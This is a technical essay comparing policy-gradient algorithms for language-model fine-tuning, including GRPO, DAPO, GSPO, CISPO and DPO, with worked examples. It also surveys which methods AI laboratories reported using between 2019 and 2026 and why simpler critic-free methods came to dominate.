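Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. It gives two reasons for removing the critic. The critic is typically as large as the policy, and since the reward model usually scores only the last token, it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token before that. GRPO keeps PPO's importance ratio and clipping, samples a group of $G$ answers to each question, and gives every token of answer $i$ the advantage

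$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{S}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $S$ is their standard deviation. In the example the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.255, so the advantages are 1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18. (That standard deviation divides the squared differences by four. PyTorch, a common software library for this work, divides by three unless told otherwise, which makes all four advantages 13% smaller.)

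| Score | RLOO | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.57 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.13 | −0.39 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | −1.18 | −0.30 |

GRPO also adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, whereas PPO for language models subtracts it from each token's reward before computing advantages. GRPO's advantage is therefore a simple function of the scores. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the sampled token, the penalty term is $u - \log u - 1$, which is zero when both models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise.

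*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, used a learned reward model in its experiments, although GRPO is now associated with checkable answers. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question, from a set of about 144,000 questions, and raised accuracy on a competition mathematics benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. It made only one update per batch of answers, so the clipping that GRPO inherits from PPO had no effect. DeepSeek therefore tested something close to REINFORCE, with the group's mean reward subtracted from each reward and the result divided by the group's standard deviation.

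### Should the standard deviation be there?

If the differences in the example were ten times smaller, with scores of 0.54, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.47, RLOO's advantages would also shrink tenfold, but GRPO's would not change. This is useful if the reward model can reliably distinguish 0.54 from 0.47, because the policy then learns as much from small differences in score as from large ones. If the difference is within the reward model's error, GRPO trains on noise as strongly as it would on a real difference.

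Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, raise this objection and two more. The division biases the estimate, because the standard deviation is calculated from the same scores it divides. Training also rewards beating the other answers in a small group, which in their view encourages overfitting to particular prompts. They also say that when all the scores are similar, the standard deviation approaches zero and the advantage "explodes". This last point seems overstated, because in a group of $G$ answers no score can lie more than $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. With four answers, no advantage can exceed 1.73. The main problem is that a trivial difference in scores can produce the same advantage as a large one.

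When a checker marks answers right or wrong, dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each question counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that questions with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong gain weight because their standard deviation is low, and it proposes a corrected version called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, uses the example of a group split seven to one and concludes that such groups dominate the update while evenly split ones hardly count.

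The effect is smaller than that. With rewards of 1 and 0, a group of eight with one right answer has a standard deviation of 0.33, against 0.5 for an evenly split group. The one right answer gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each right answer in the even group. But the absolute values of all eight advantages add up to 5.3 in the lopsided group and 8 in the even one. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the totals are 1.75 and 4. The division therefore raises the lopsided group's influence from 44% to 66% of the even group's.

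If $p$ is the policy's chance of answering a question correctly, an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards has $p$ as its objective. With large groups, and apart from clipping, GRPO's objective is $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) recounts this result and extends it to small groups. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$. Under GRPO, raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 2% therefore counts roughly four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

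Whether the division is a fault depends on the goal of training. It is a bias if the goal is average accuracy. But Lambert notes that questions with one correct answer among many failures may be the most valuable, and that removing the division weakens their signal. Someone who cares more about learning to solve hard problems could reasonably want the division, although it favours nearly solved questions just as much.

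Hu and colleagues keep a division but move it. REINFORCE++ in its basic form needs only one answer per prompt. It subtracts the KL cost from the score, then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, typically 1,024 answers or more:

$$A_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{A_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

Over that many answers the mean and standard deviation are almost constant, so the bias nearly disappears. But the batch mean has the same weakness as the running average. If the batch has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, our four answers get advantages of 1.5, 0.5, 0.25 and −0.25, and three of them become more likely because the prompt was easy. For multi-step tasks and tool use, Hu and colleagues therefore recommend a second version that first subtracts the group's own mean, as GRPO does, then divides by the standard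 deviation of the results across the whole batch. If that standard deviation is 0.2, the advantages are 2, 0, −0.5 and −1.5, and every prompt in the batch has the same divisor.

The name REINFORCE++ is a little misleading, since both versions use PPO's clipped objective. Hu and colleagues describe the second version as PPO with $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set to 1 and normalisation in place of the critic. They also replace GRPO's KL term with half the square of $\log u$. If a token is ten times as likely under the reference model as under the policy ($u = 10$), GRPO's term is 6.7 and theirs is 2.7, and the gap widens quickly as $u$ grows.

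### Length

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, so each answer's advantage is divided among its tokens. The answer that scored 0.2 has an advantage of −1.18. Each token's share is −0.0118 if the answer is 100 tokens long, and −0.00118 if it is 1,000 tokens long. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that GRPO therefore penalises longer wrong answers less and reinforces shorter right answers more.

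Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum permitted length. The paper tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, using a checker to score the answers. Answers kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward had nearly stopped improving, but not under Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test benchmarks. These results suggest that the divisor in GRPO's loss causes some of the growth in length that researchers had read as a sign that a model was learning to reason at length.

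All five open-source PPO implementations that the paper examined use the same division, although PPO's objective doesn't require it. The paper suggests that programmers may have kept the practice from pretraining, where averaging does no harm because every training sequence has the same length.

Dr. GRPO also removes the standard deviation, so its advantages are 0.40, 0, −0.10 and −0.30 (the last column of the table above). Lambert shows that these are RLOO's advantages multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. Apart from that factor, the two repairs turn GRPO into RLOO with PPO's clipping.

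### DAPO: uneven limits and no empty groups

In *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, plain GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter model scored 30% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, where DeepSeek had reported 47%. A set of changes raised the score to 50%. All the runs used a checker that gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty.

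One problem was that the policy's entropy fell quickly, until some groups of answers were nearly identical. The ByteDance team traced this partly to the upper clipping limit. If the limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes. A token at 0.9 would have a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the limit never affects it. Likely tokens can therefore become near-certain, while unlikely ones rise only slowly. In the team's runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

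DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The difference compounds from batch to batch. If the limit were a strict ceiling and a token reached it in every batch, the token's probability would take 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 with a limit of 1.2, and 16 with a limit of 1.28. The team kept the lower limit at 0.8 because lowering it would let the probabilities of unlikely tokens fall to zero, and the policy would never sample those tokens again. Unlike DeepSeek's original experiment, DAPO takes 16 gradient steps on each batch, so the policy can change enough within a batch for clipping to take effect.

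A second change deals with groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. All the advantages in such a group are zero, so the model learns nothing from it. These groups take up a growing share of each batch as more questions become easy during training. DAPO discards them and keeps sampling new questions until the batch is full, a procedure called dynamic sampling. The problem arises mainly when answers are checked as right or wrong, because a learned reward model rarely gives answers exactly the same score.

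*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO's filter for mostly discarding the hardest and easiest questions, which narrows training to those of medium difficulty. With DAPO's 16 answers per question, that range is fairly wide. A question the policy solves 2% of the time has a 28% chance of getting at least one right answer and so passing the filter. When all 16 answers are wrong, plain GRPO learns nothing from them either. Still, the filter replaces these failed attempts with easier questions, and it never draws extra answers for a question that narrowly failed to pass. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of answers with the question.

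DAPO also changes the averaging by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has equal weight whichever answer it is in. Lambert's worked example has two answers with equal advantages, one of four tokens and one of seven. GRPO's averaging gives each token in the short answer a gradient of 0.25 and each token in the long one 0.14, while DAPO's gives every token 0.18.

### GSPO: one ratio for the whole answer

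In PPO and GRPO, each token has its own importance ratio, but the reward applies to the whole answer. Zheng and colleagues proposed group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) in 2025 to remove this mismatch. According to Lambert, the practical motive was instability in long answers and in mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token and are prone to numerical problems. One token with an extreme ratio can dominate an update, or clipping can exclude scattered tokens in the middle of an answer.

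GSPO keeps GRPO's advantage and gives every token in an answer the same ratio, the geometric mean of the individual ones:

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i|x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Suppose an answer of 2,000 tokens has a positive advantage, and one token has a ratio of 1.5 while the others have stayed at 1. PPO drops that one token. GSPO keeps the whole answer, because the geometric mean of the ratios is 1.0002, within the default limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004 that Lambert lists. If every token's ratio had instead risen by 0.05%, none would be near PPO's limit, but the mean would be 1.0005 and GSPO would drop all 2,000 tokens.

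Those limits on the average ratio are narrow, but they still allow the probability of a long answer to change a lot. If an answer has 2,000 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.0005, it has become 2.7 times as likely as before. The product of the ratios, 2.7, is the correct importance weight for the answer. GSPO uses the 2,000th root of that product instead, which is no longer an exact correction but varies much less with length.

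GSPO's importance weight probably does nothing beyond deciding what to clip. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with two versions of GSPO, one of which kept the clipping but left out the importance weights. The learning curves mostly overlapped. This is unsurprising at the default clipping limits, because an unclipped answer whose weight has moved toward its limit still has a weight within 0.04% of 1. GSPO's contribution is probably a different rule for when to stop updating on an answer.

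*HISPO* (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that a single ratio for an entire reasoning trace can't distinguish its parts. Its method works with segments of an answer, a level between GRPO's individual tokens and GSPO's whole answers.

### CISPO: limit the weight, keep the gradient

A token that PPO clips contributes nothing more to the update. This is a poor outcome if the token is rare and important, for example a word that begins a useful change of approach, since such a token's probability can rise past the limit quickly. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company MiniMax, introduced clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) to keep these tokens in. Its objective averages, over all tokens in the group,

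$$\text{sg}\big(\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\; A_t\, \log \pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})$$

where sg (stop-gradient) tells the software to treat the weight as a fixed number. The gradient comes only from $\log \pi_\theta$, as in REINFORCE, and the weight scales it.

Suppose a token has a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of 0.53, and PPO and CISPO both use limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Without a limit, the gradient would be $1.5 \times 0.53 = 0.80$ times $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. In PPO, the objective is flat at that point, so the gradient is zero. In CISPO, the gradient is $1.2 \times 0.53 = 0.64$ times $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, so the token continues to become more likely.

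The contrast looks different in the other three cases. The table gives the number that multiplies $A_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$.

| Ratio | Advantage | PPO | CISPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | Positive | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | Negative | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | Positive | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | Negative | 0 | 0.8 |

PPO puts no cap on the multiplier when a bad token has become more likely. At a ratio of 20, the update would be weighted by 20 times the advantage. For this reason verl, a widely used training library, adds a limit of 3, which appears in Lambert's list of defaults. CISPO bounds the multiplier in every case, but a token that has already moved far enough in the right direction keeps moving for as long as the trainer reuses the batch.

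*MiniMax-M1* also gives a single formula that covers both CISPO's rule and PPO's. The formula multiplies each token's term in CISPO by a mask, and setting the mask to 0 where PPO would clip and 1 elsewhere restores PPO's stopping rule. In MiniMax's own test on mathematics problems with checkable answers, CISPO matched DAPO's score in half as many training steps.

### Kimi's squared objective

The report on Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from Moonshot AI, has an objective that looks quite unlike the others. It begins with the policy that would be ideal for the next update. Suppose we want to maximise the expected score minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the current policy. The solution has a known form:

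$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. After taking logarithms and rearranging, $r - \tau\log Z - \tau\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{old}})$ is zero for every answer. Training can therefore try to make the square of that quantity small:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(r(x,y) - b(x) - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}\Big)^2\right]$$

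The baseline $b$ replaces $\tau \log Z$, which nobody can compute exactly because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. It is set to the average score of the sampled answers, which is easy to compute.

With $b = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, the target for the answer that scored 0.9 is $e^{0.4} = 1.49$ times its old probability. The next answer should keep its old probability, and the last two should fall to 0.90 and 0.74 times theirs. The gradient starts as an ordinary policy gradient with advantage $r - b$ and shrinks as an answer nears its target. If the best answer overshoots to a ratio of 1.5, the gradient reverses slightly and pulls it back, whereas PPO would stop updating on that answer and CISPO would keep raising its probability.

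Replacing $\tau\log Z$ with an average introduces an error, however. If the four answers were the only possible ones and equally likely, their target ratios would have to average 1, but they average 1.03, so no policy can meet them all. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that objectives of this type are biased unless the baseline equals the true normaliser. The approximation is good when $\tau$ is large, which keeps policy updates small, but poor when $\tau$ is small and allows larger updates. In the example, the correct baseline is 0.53 at $\tau = 1$, close to the average of 0.50, but 0.76 at $\tau = 0.1$.

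### DPO: no sampling and no separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same closed form to leave out the reinforcement-learning stage altogether. This time the starting point is the reference model, with the KL coefficient $\beta$. Solving the formula for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

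Any policy thus implies a set of scores, namely the ones for which it would be ideal. The Bradley-Terry loss for reward models depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the uncomputable $Z$ cancels. Substituting the policy's implied scores into that loss leaves

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

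where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other. The policy trains on the human comparisons directly, as a reward model would. Only two models are in memory, the policy and the reference, and the policy writes nothing during training.

Instead of the four scores in the example, DPO would need a person's judgement that, say, the first answer is better than the last. It would learn the same thing from that pair whether the gap in scores was 0.7 or 0.07. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's log-ratio falls further. The probability they lose goes to answers that no labeller has seen.

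The main weakness of training offline is that DPO uses only stored pairs, which may come from another model entirely, so the data may not show bad habits the policy develops during training. The algorithms above score the policy's current outputs, so a new bad habit appears in the samples and lowers the reward, provided the reward model can detect it. Labelling fresh answers between rounds of DPO reduces the problem but brings back some of the sampling that DPO was meant to avoid.

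### In what sense these algorithms are simple

The table lists the models that each algorithm needs, which makes the removals easiest to see. The first three rows assume a reward model and a KL penalty. The rows for Dr. GRPO and DAPO follow the setups in their papers, which used a checker and no KL penalty.

| Algorithm | Models besides the policy | Learned value estimate | Answers per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
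| PPO | Reference, reward model, critic | Yes | One is enough |
| REINFORCE, basic REINFORCE++ | Reference, reward model | No | One is enough |
| RLOO, GRPO | Reference, reward model | No | Several |
| Dr. GRPO, DAPO | None | No | Several |
| DPO | Reference | No | None; stored pairs |

Removing the critic also reduces the number of settings. A critic needs its own learning rate, a weight for its loss, $\lambda$, and often a clipping range for its predictions. RLOO replaces all of these with the number of answers per prompt. Later fixes add settings of their own. DAPO has two clipping limits, a filter on groups, and a penalty for long answers that begins at 16,384 tokens and grows until generation stops at 20,480.

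The working code is still long. Schulman and colleagues presented PPO as a change of a few lines to an ordinary policy-gradient program, and the clipped loss takes three lines in Lambert's sample code. But computing the ratio in those lines requires the probability of every token under the policy that generated it. In a large system, one set of machines generates the answers and another does the training, so the software has to record those probabilities at generation, recompute them on the training machines, and track them through each gradient step. Lambert describes this bookkeeping as a substantial part of what a distributed training framework does, and all of it is still needed when the critic is dropped.

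## What laboratories have published, and what habit and secrecy explain

Researchers publish far more algorithms than developers use on the models they release, so evidence that a few simple ones dominate has to come from the developers' own reports. The table lists what developers reported between 2019 and July 2026 for influential models and a few with unusually full documentation. In the table, "checks" means verifiable rewards, and a "judge" is a language model that assesses answers, often in writing, before giving a score or a preference. In rejection sampling, the developer generates several answers, keeps those that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes on them.

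| Date | Model and developer | Algorithm | Source of reward | Value function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sept 2019 | Fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI | PPO | Reward model | Yes |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT, OpenAI | PPO | Reward model | Yes |
| April 2022 | Helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic | PPO | Reward model | Standard in PPO |
| July 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, Meta | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Two reward models | Standard in PPO |
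| Feb 2024 | Gemma, Google | Variant of REINFORCE | Reward model | None described |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek | GRPO | Reward models, some rules | No |
| July 2024 | Llama 3, Meta | Rejection sampling, then DPO | Human comparisons | No |
| Nov 2024 | Tülu 3, Allen Institute for AI | DPO, then PPO | Comparisons, then checks | Yes |
| Dec 2024 | Qwen2.5, Alibaba | DPO, then GRPO | Reward model in the GRPO stage | No |
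| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek | GRPO | Checks, later also reward models | No |
| Jan 2025 | Kimi k1.5, Moonshot | Squared objective | Checks, some of them by a model | No |
| April 2025 | Seed1.5-Thinking, ByteDance | VAPO and DAPO | Checks and a reward model | Yes, in VAPO |
| May 2025 | Qwen3, Alibaba | GRPO | Checks, later also reward models | No |
| June 2025 | Magistral, Mistral | Modified GRPO | Checks | No |
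| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1, MiniMax | CISPO | Checks and judges | No |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2, Moonshot | Squared objective | Checks and the model's own comparisons | No |
| Nov 2025 | Olmo 3, Allen Institute for AI | DPO, then modified GRPO | Checks and a judge | No |
| Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot | Clipped policy gradient with a squared penalty | Checks and judges | No |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek | GRPO, then on-policy distillation | Checks and a judge | No |
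| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot | Reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation | Checks, among others | Not stated in the abstract |

The four earliest entries all use PPO. In 2024 developers chose different methods, and only the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, still used PPO. Of the eleven entries since January 2025, nine have no value function. Only five of the eleven use GRPO, although it is reputed to be the standard method. All nine recipes without a value function sample several answers to each prompt and use the group's average score as the baseline.

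ByteDance is the clear exception, having trained Seed1.5-Thinking with DAPO and also with VAPO, a descendant of PPO that keeps the critic. No developer in the table reported training with a Q-network, a second-order step like TRPO's, or tree search. On that evidence, simple policy gradients do dominate, at least among published recipes. But the eleven entries reflect fewer than eleven independent decisions, because Moonshot made four of the models and DeepSeek two, and five of the seven developers are Chinese companies.

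### Human feedback in the newer recipes

Laboratories were already training on human preferences without a critic before DeepSeek-R1 made verifiable rewards fashionable. DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2.5 were trained this way in 2024, using learned reward models, and Gemma apparently was too. These dates do not fit the explanation that critics disappeared because verifiable rewards replaced human preferences.

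Human involvement has shrunk since then. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek V4* that it dropped conventional reward models when training V4. On tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself grades outputs against written rubrics, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

Moonshot describes a similar approach in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). On creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 compares pairs of its own answers using rubrics, some of which Moonshot's staff wrote for particular instructions. Moonshot first trained K2 to judge using preference data. During training it keeps updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that the improvement carries over to subjective tasks. The report calls this judge a "critic", but it only compares finished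 answers, so it is not a value function.

Neither company trains on human comparisons exactly as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Publications since 2025 provide good evidence about which algorithms developers use with checks and judges. They provide much less about the original form of human feedback, and most of the published evidence on that dates from 2024 or earlier.

### One laboratory's revisions

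Moonshot has published enough to show how a recipe changes between models. For K2, it kept the squared objective of k1.5 and made three additions. It limited answer length for each type of task and penalised answers that ran over. It added a loss on hand-picked examples to guard against forgetting. It also started training with a high sampling temperature, which makes outputs more random, to encourage exploration, and lowered it as training went on.

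For K2.5, Moonshot changed the objective back to an ordinary policy gradient with the group's average as the baseline, and still kept the policy close to the old one through a separate squared penalty on each token. It also added stricter clipping than PPO's, which ignores every token outside the permitted range regardless of its advantage. Moonshot found this essential for stable training on long tasks with tools, because the software that generates text and the software that trains on it compute slightly different probabilities.

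The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, but names no algorithm. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a newsletter's technical account of the full report, adds that Moonshot trained nine complete models, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, and then distilled them into one. Moonshot set the effort levels through the reward, scoring an answer −1 if it exceeded its token budget and lowering the budget step by step to produce the lower-effort models. The account also mentions a per-token regulariser that handles answers begun under one version of the policy and finished under another. This sounds like a continuation of K2.5's penalty, but the account does not give the formula.

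Other researchers have built on Moonshot's published methods, as they have on GRPO. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* puts some versions of OAPL and KARL, two methods from 2026, in the same family as k1.5 and K2. The methods in this family measure how far the policy has moved from its most recent version, whereas related methods such as A*-PO measure from a fixed starting point.

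### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

OpenAI described InstructGPT in enough detail for others to copy it. A year later, in the GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, it withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. It confirmed that GPT-4 had gone through RLHF, but outsiders learned little more about the optimiser than the heading "model=ppo" on a chart comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it attributed the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning and showed that performance rose with the amount of it, but did not name the algorithm. In August 2025 it released the weights of two gpt-oss models and wrote only that their training resembled that of o3, another of its reasoning models.

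Anthropic named PPO as its training algorithm in a paper of April 2022. In December 2022 it published Constitutional AI, a method that replaces many of the human comparisons with a model's judgements. Its later system cards are less specific. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and training in selected character traits, but not the algorithm used for any of them.

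Google has published more about how it trained Gemma, the family whose weights it releases, than about how it trained Gemini. Its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 mentions verifiable rewards, judges, a large increase in the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and changes to the algorithm that made long runs more stable, but it does not describe those changes. The first Gemma used a variant of REINFORCE. Gemma 3, from March 2025, combined a method that trains the policy to match the best of several sampled answers with two methods that average weights, one across separately trained reward models and the other across separately trained policies.

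None of the flagship documents contains enough detail to complete a row of the table. All three companies use reinforcement learning and have used rewards from people or from models standing in for people. The documents don't show whether any of the companies trains a critic today.

Companies write some documents for researchers and others for customers or regulators, so a missing algorithm may reflect nothing more than the intended reader. DeepSeek named GRPO in its V4 report and in the model card posted with the weights. In the same week, DeepSeek (2026) issued formal technical documentation for V4 that covers the attention mechanism, the optimiser and the licence in some detail but never mentions reinforcement learning. Its account of training after pretraining refers only to question-and-answer pairs, most of them from DeepSeek's own research team. Someone who read only this document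 would probably conclude that V4 had only supervised fine-tuning.

### The case for habit

PPO became the algorithm for human feedback without winning an open contest. OpenAI researchers invented it, and when the company announced it in July 2017, it called PPO its default reinforcement-learning algorithm. Two years later OpenAI applied it to GPT-2. John Schulman, PPO's best-known inventor, was also an author of the InstructGPT paper. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had worked on the GPT-2 experiments, left to help found Anthropic, and both were authors of its 2022 paper. Three of the first four entries in the table therefore come from one circle of colleagues, so their agreement on PPO is much less informative than it looks.

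Shared code spread the choice further. TRL, which became the most familiar open library for this kind of training, began in 2020 as an implementation of PPO for GPT-2. A team that downloads a library gets its algorithm along with many smaller decisions that perhaps nobody has examined. The best evidence of this is the needless division by answer length that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found in all five open PPO implementations. Developers more likely copied this step than arrived at it through five separate tests.

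GRPO spread in a similar way, though less neatly than people usually say. DeepSeek published it in February 2024, and Alibaba was using it for a mathematics model by that September, well before R1 gave the method a famous success in January 2025. TRL added GRPO the month R1 came out, and Mistral and Ai2 built on it during the year. Academic work followed the companies. *APPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes ByteDance's DAPO and MiniMax's CISPO alongside methods from universities, so algorithms from company reports are now part of the standard background for new research.

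Large runs also discourage experiment, probably more because of the time at risk than the money. MiniMax put the rental cost of M1's full reinforcement-learning run, which took three weeks on 512 graphics processors, at about $535,000. A well-funded laboratory can afford to lose that much, and smaller trials cost less. Moonshot, according to the newsletter account of K3, limited experiments with a million tokens of context to a few hundred processors. But a developer with a release date and a working recipe has little reason to risk three weeks on a different algorithm unless it expects a substantial gain. Consistent with this, DeepSeek kept GRPO for the V4 specialists, with settings close to those of its earlier models.

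Habit also explains why some parts of an algorithm survive without having any effect. GRPO inherited PPO's clipping, which did nothing in DeepSeek's original experiment. K2's extra loss against forgetting may well be useful, but its name, PTX, and its place in the objective come from a term OpenAI added to PPO for InstructGPT in 2022. Moonshot kept both even though it had replaced nearly everything else in that recipe.

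### The case for selective publication

A company that found a much better algorithm would have good reason to keep it secret, and the GPT-4 report gives competition as a reason for withholding the training method. The strongest models are also the least documented. Moonshot itself wrote in July 2026 that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. If the table omits the best models, it may also omit the best methods, and simple algorithms may appear dominant partly because of who publishes.

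Even companies that publish a lot are selective. Moonshot released the sandbox software in which K3's agents practised, along with fast code for its attention layers, but the sandbox repository contains no reinforcement-learning code. A laboratory that tried a critic on a large model and saw no benefit would usually not report it, and neither would one that saw a benefit it wanted to keep to itself, so outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart.

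Secrecy explains less than it seems to. Closed laboratories can read DeepSeek's papers without revealing their own methods, which is some reason to expect their recipes to be at least as good as the published ones, but no reason to expect them to be more elaborate. Any advantage they have could come from a critic, but it could as easily come from better tasks, cleaner rewards, more compute or an algorithm simpler than GRPO. Google's Gemma reports, the closest available view of one of these companies' methods, describe unfamiliar techniques, but none of them returns to the more complex algorithms of 2016.

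The performance gap loosely limits how much a secret algorithm could be improving results. According to the newsletter account, K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent composite of benchmarks, against 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, K3 scored 88.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8%. K3 was further behind on two tests of research-level reasoning. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of an algorithm, because the models differ in size, data and much else, and a weakness elsewhere could hide a large gain from a secret method. But if a secret method transformed the results of training, some very large disadvantage would have to offset it to leave the scores this close.

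### What the move away from critics rules out

Habit alone doesn't explain which algorithms laboratories use. PPO with a critic was the norm from 2019 to 2023 but had largely lost that position by early 2025, although the old code still worked and every large laboratory knew how to run it.

Developers gave reasons for leaving PPO. DeepSeek objected to the critic's size and doubtful accuracy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), which surveys the field, calls GRPO, DeepSeek's alternative, a turning point for training on reasoning. Meta reported that it had tried PPO for Llama 3, but that DPO needed less compute at scale and performed better, especially at following instructions. Moonshot suggested in the k1.5 report that even a perfect critic might do harm, because it would penalise a mistaken step although a model can learn something valuable by making the mistake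 and recovering.

Ai2 offers the clearest evidence that a laboratory can change its default algorithm within months when it sees a reason to. It trained Tülu 3 with PPO in November 2024. Three months later, it replaced PPO with GRPO in the last stage of an updated 8-billion-parameter version and left the earlier stages unchanged.

A narrower version of the habit argument could still be right. Almost every change in 2024 and early 2025 removed a component. Removing a critic saves memory and needs little new code, whereas a more elaborate method has to be built, debugged and tuned before anyone knows whether it helps. Laboratories that readily remove components might therefore be reluctant to add them. If so, the table would show how much can be removed without much loss, but it would be little evidence of what more complicated methods could gain.

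Some laboratories did try more complex methods, however. DeepSeek wrote in the R1 paper that it had tried tree search and reward models that grade individual steps, and that neither was worth the effort in large-scale training. ByteDance worked on improving critics and used the result in Seed1.5-Thinking. These are only two companies, and DeepSeek's failure with tree search in 2024 may be due as much to how it tried the method as to the method itself.

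On-policy distillation is harder to explain if laboratories are reluctant to add complexity. DeepSeek had ended the training of its previous model, V3.2, with a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. For V4 it replaced that entire stage with distillation, training the final model on its own outputs with more than ten specialist models as teachers. A simpler version would have reused the existing reinforcement-learning code and looked only at the probability of each sampled token. DeepSeek judged that version too noisy and often unstable, so it compared the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, and built a system to load teachers of up to trillions of parameters from shared storage as needed. Moonshot adopted the same general approach for K3 with nine teachers, but used the simpler signal from sampled tokens. Both companies took on a lot of engineering work at the end of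 training because they expected a better model, yet DeepSeek left the policy gradient that trained its specialists almost unchanged.

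## The view that fine-tuning a pretrained model is an easier problem

Laboratories may have lost little by dropping the critic because it solved a problem they no longer had. PPO's components come from work on networks that started with random weights, but a language model can already write sensible answers when reinforcement learning begins. Ahmadian and colleagues, at the Canadian company Cohere, made this case in 2024 for training on human preferences. Their argument has three independent premises, about the starting policy, the single score and the size of the updates.

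### A policy that starts out sensible

Earlier studies had found REINFORCE too noisy for language generation, where the policy chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step. Ahmadian and colleagues reply that those studies started from random or weak models, whereas a fine-tuned model gives most of its probability to only a few tokens at a time. In a Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, they found that after the first token of an answer, the most likely next token had about 60% of the probability and the top 16 together had more than 90%. They conclude that gradient noise is already tolerable, so reducing it further isn't worth the added bias.

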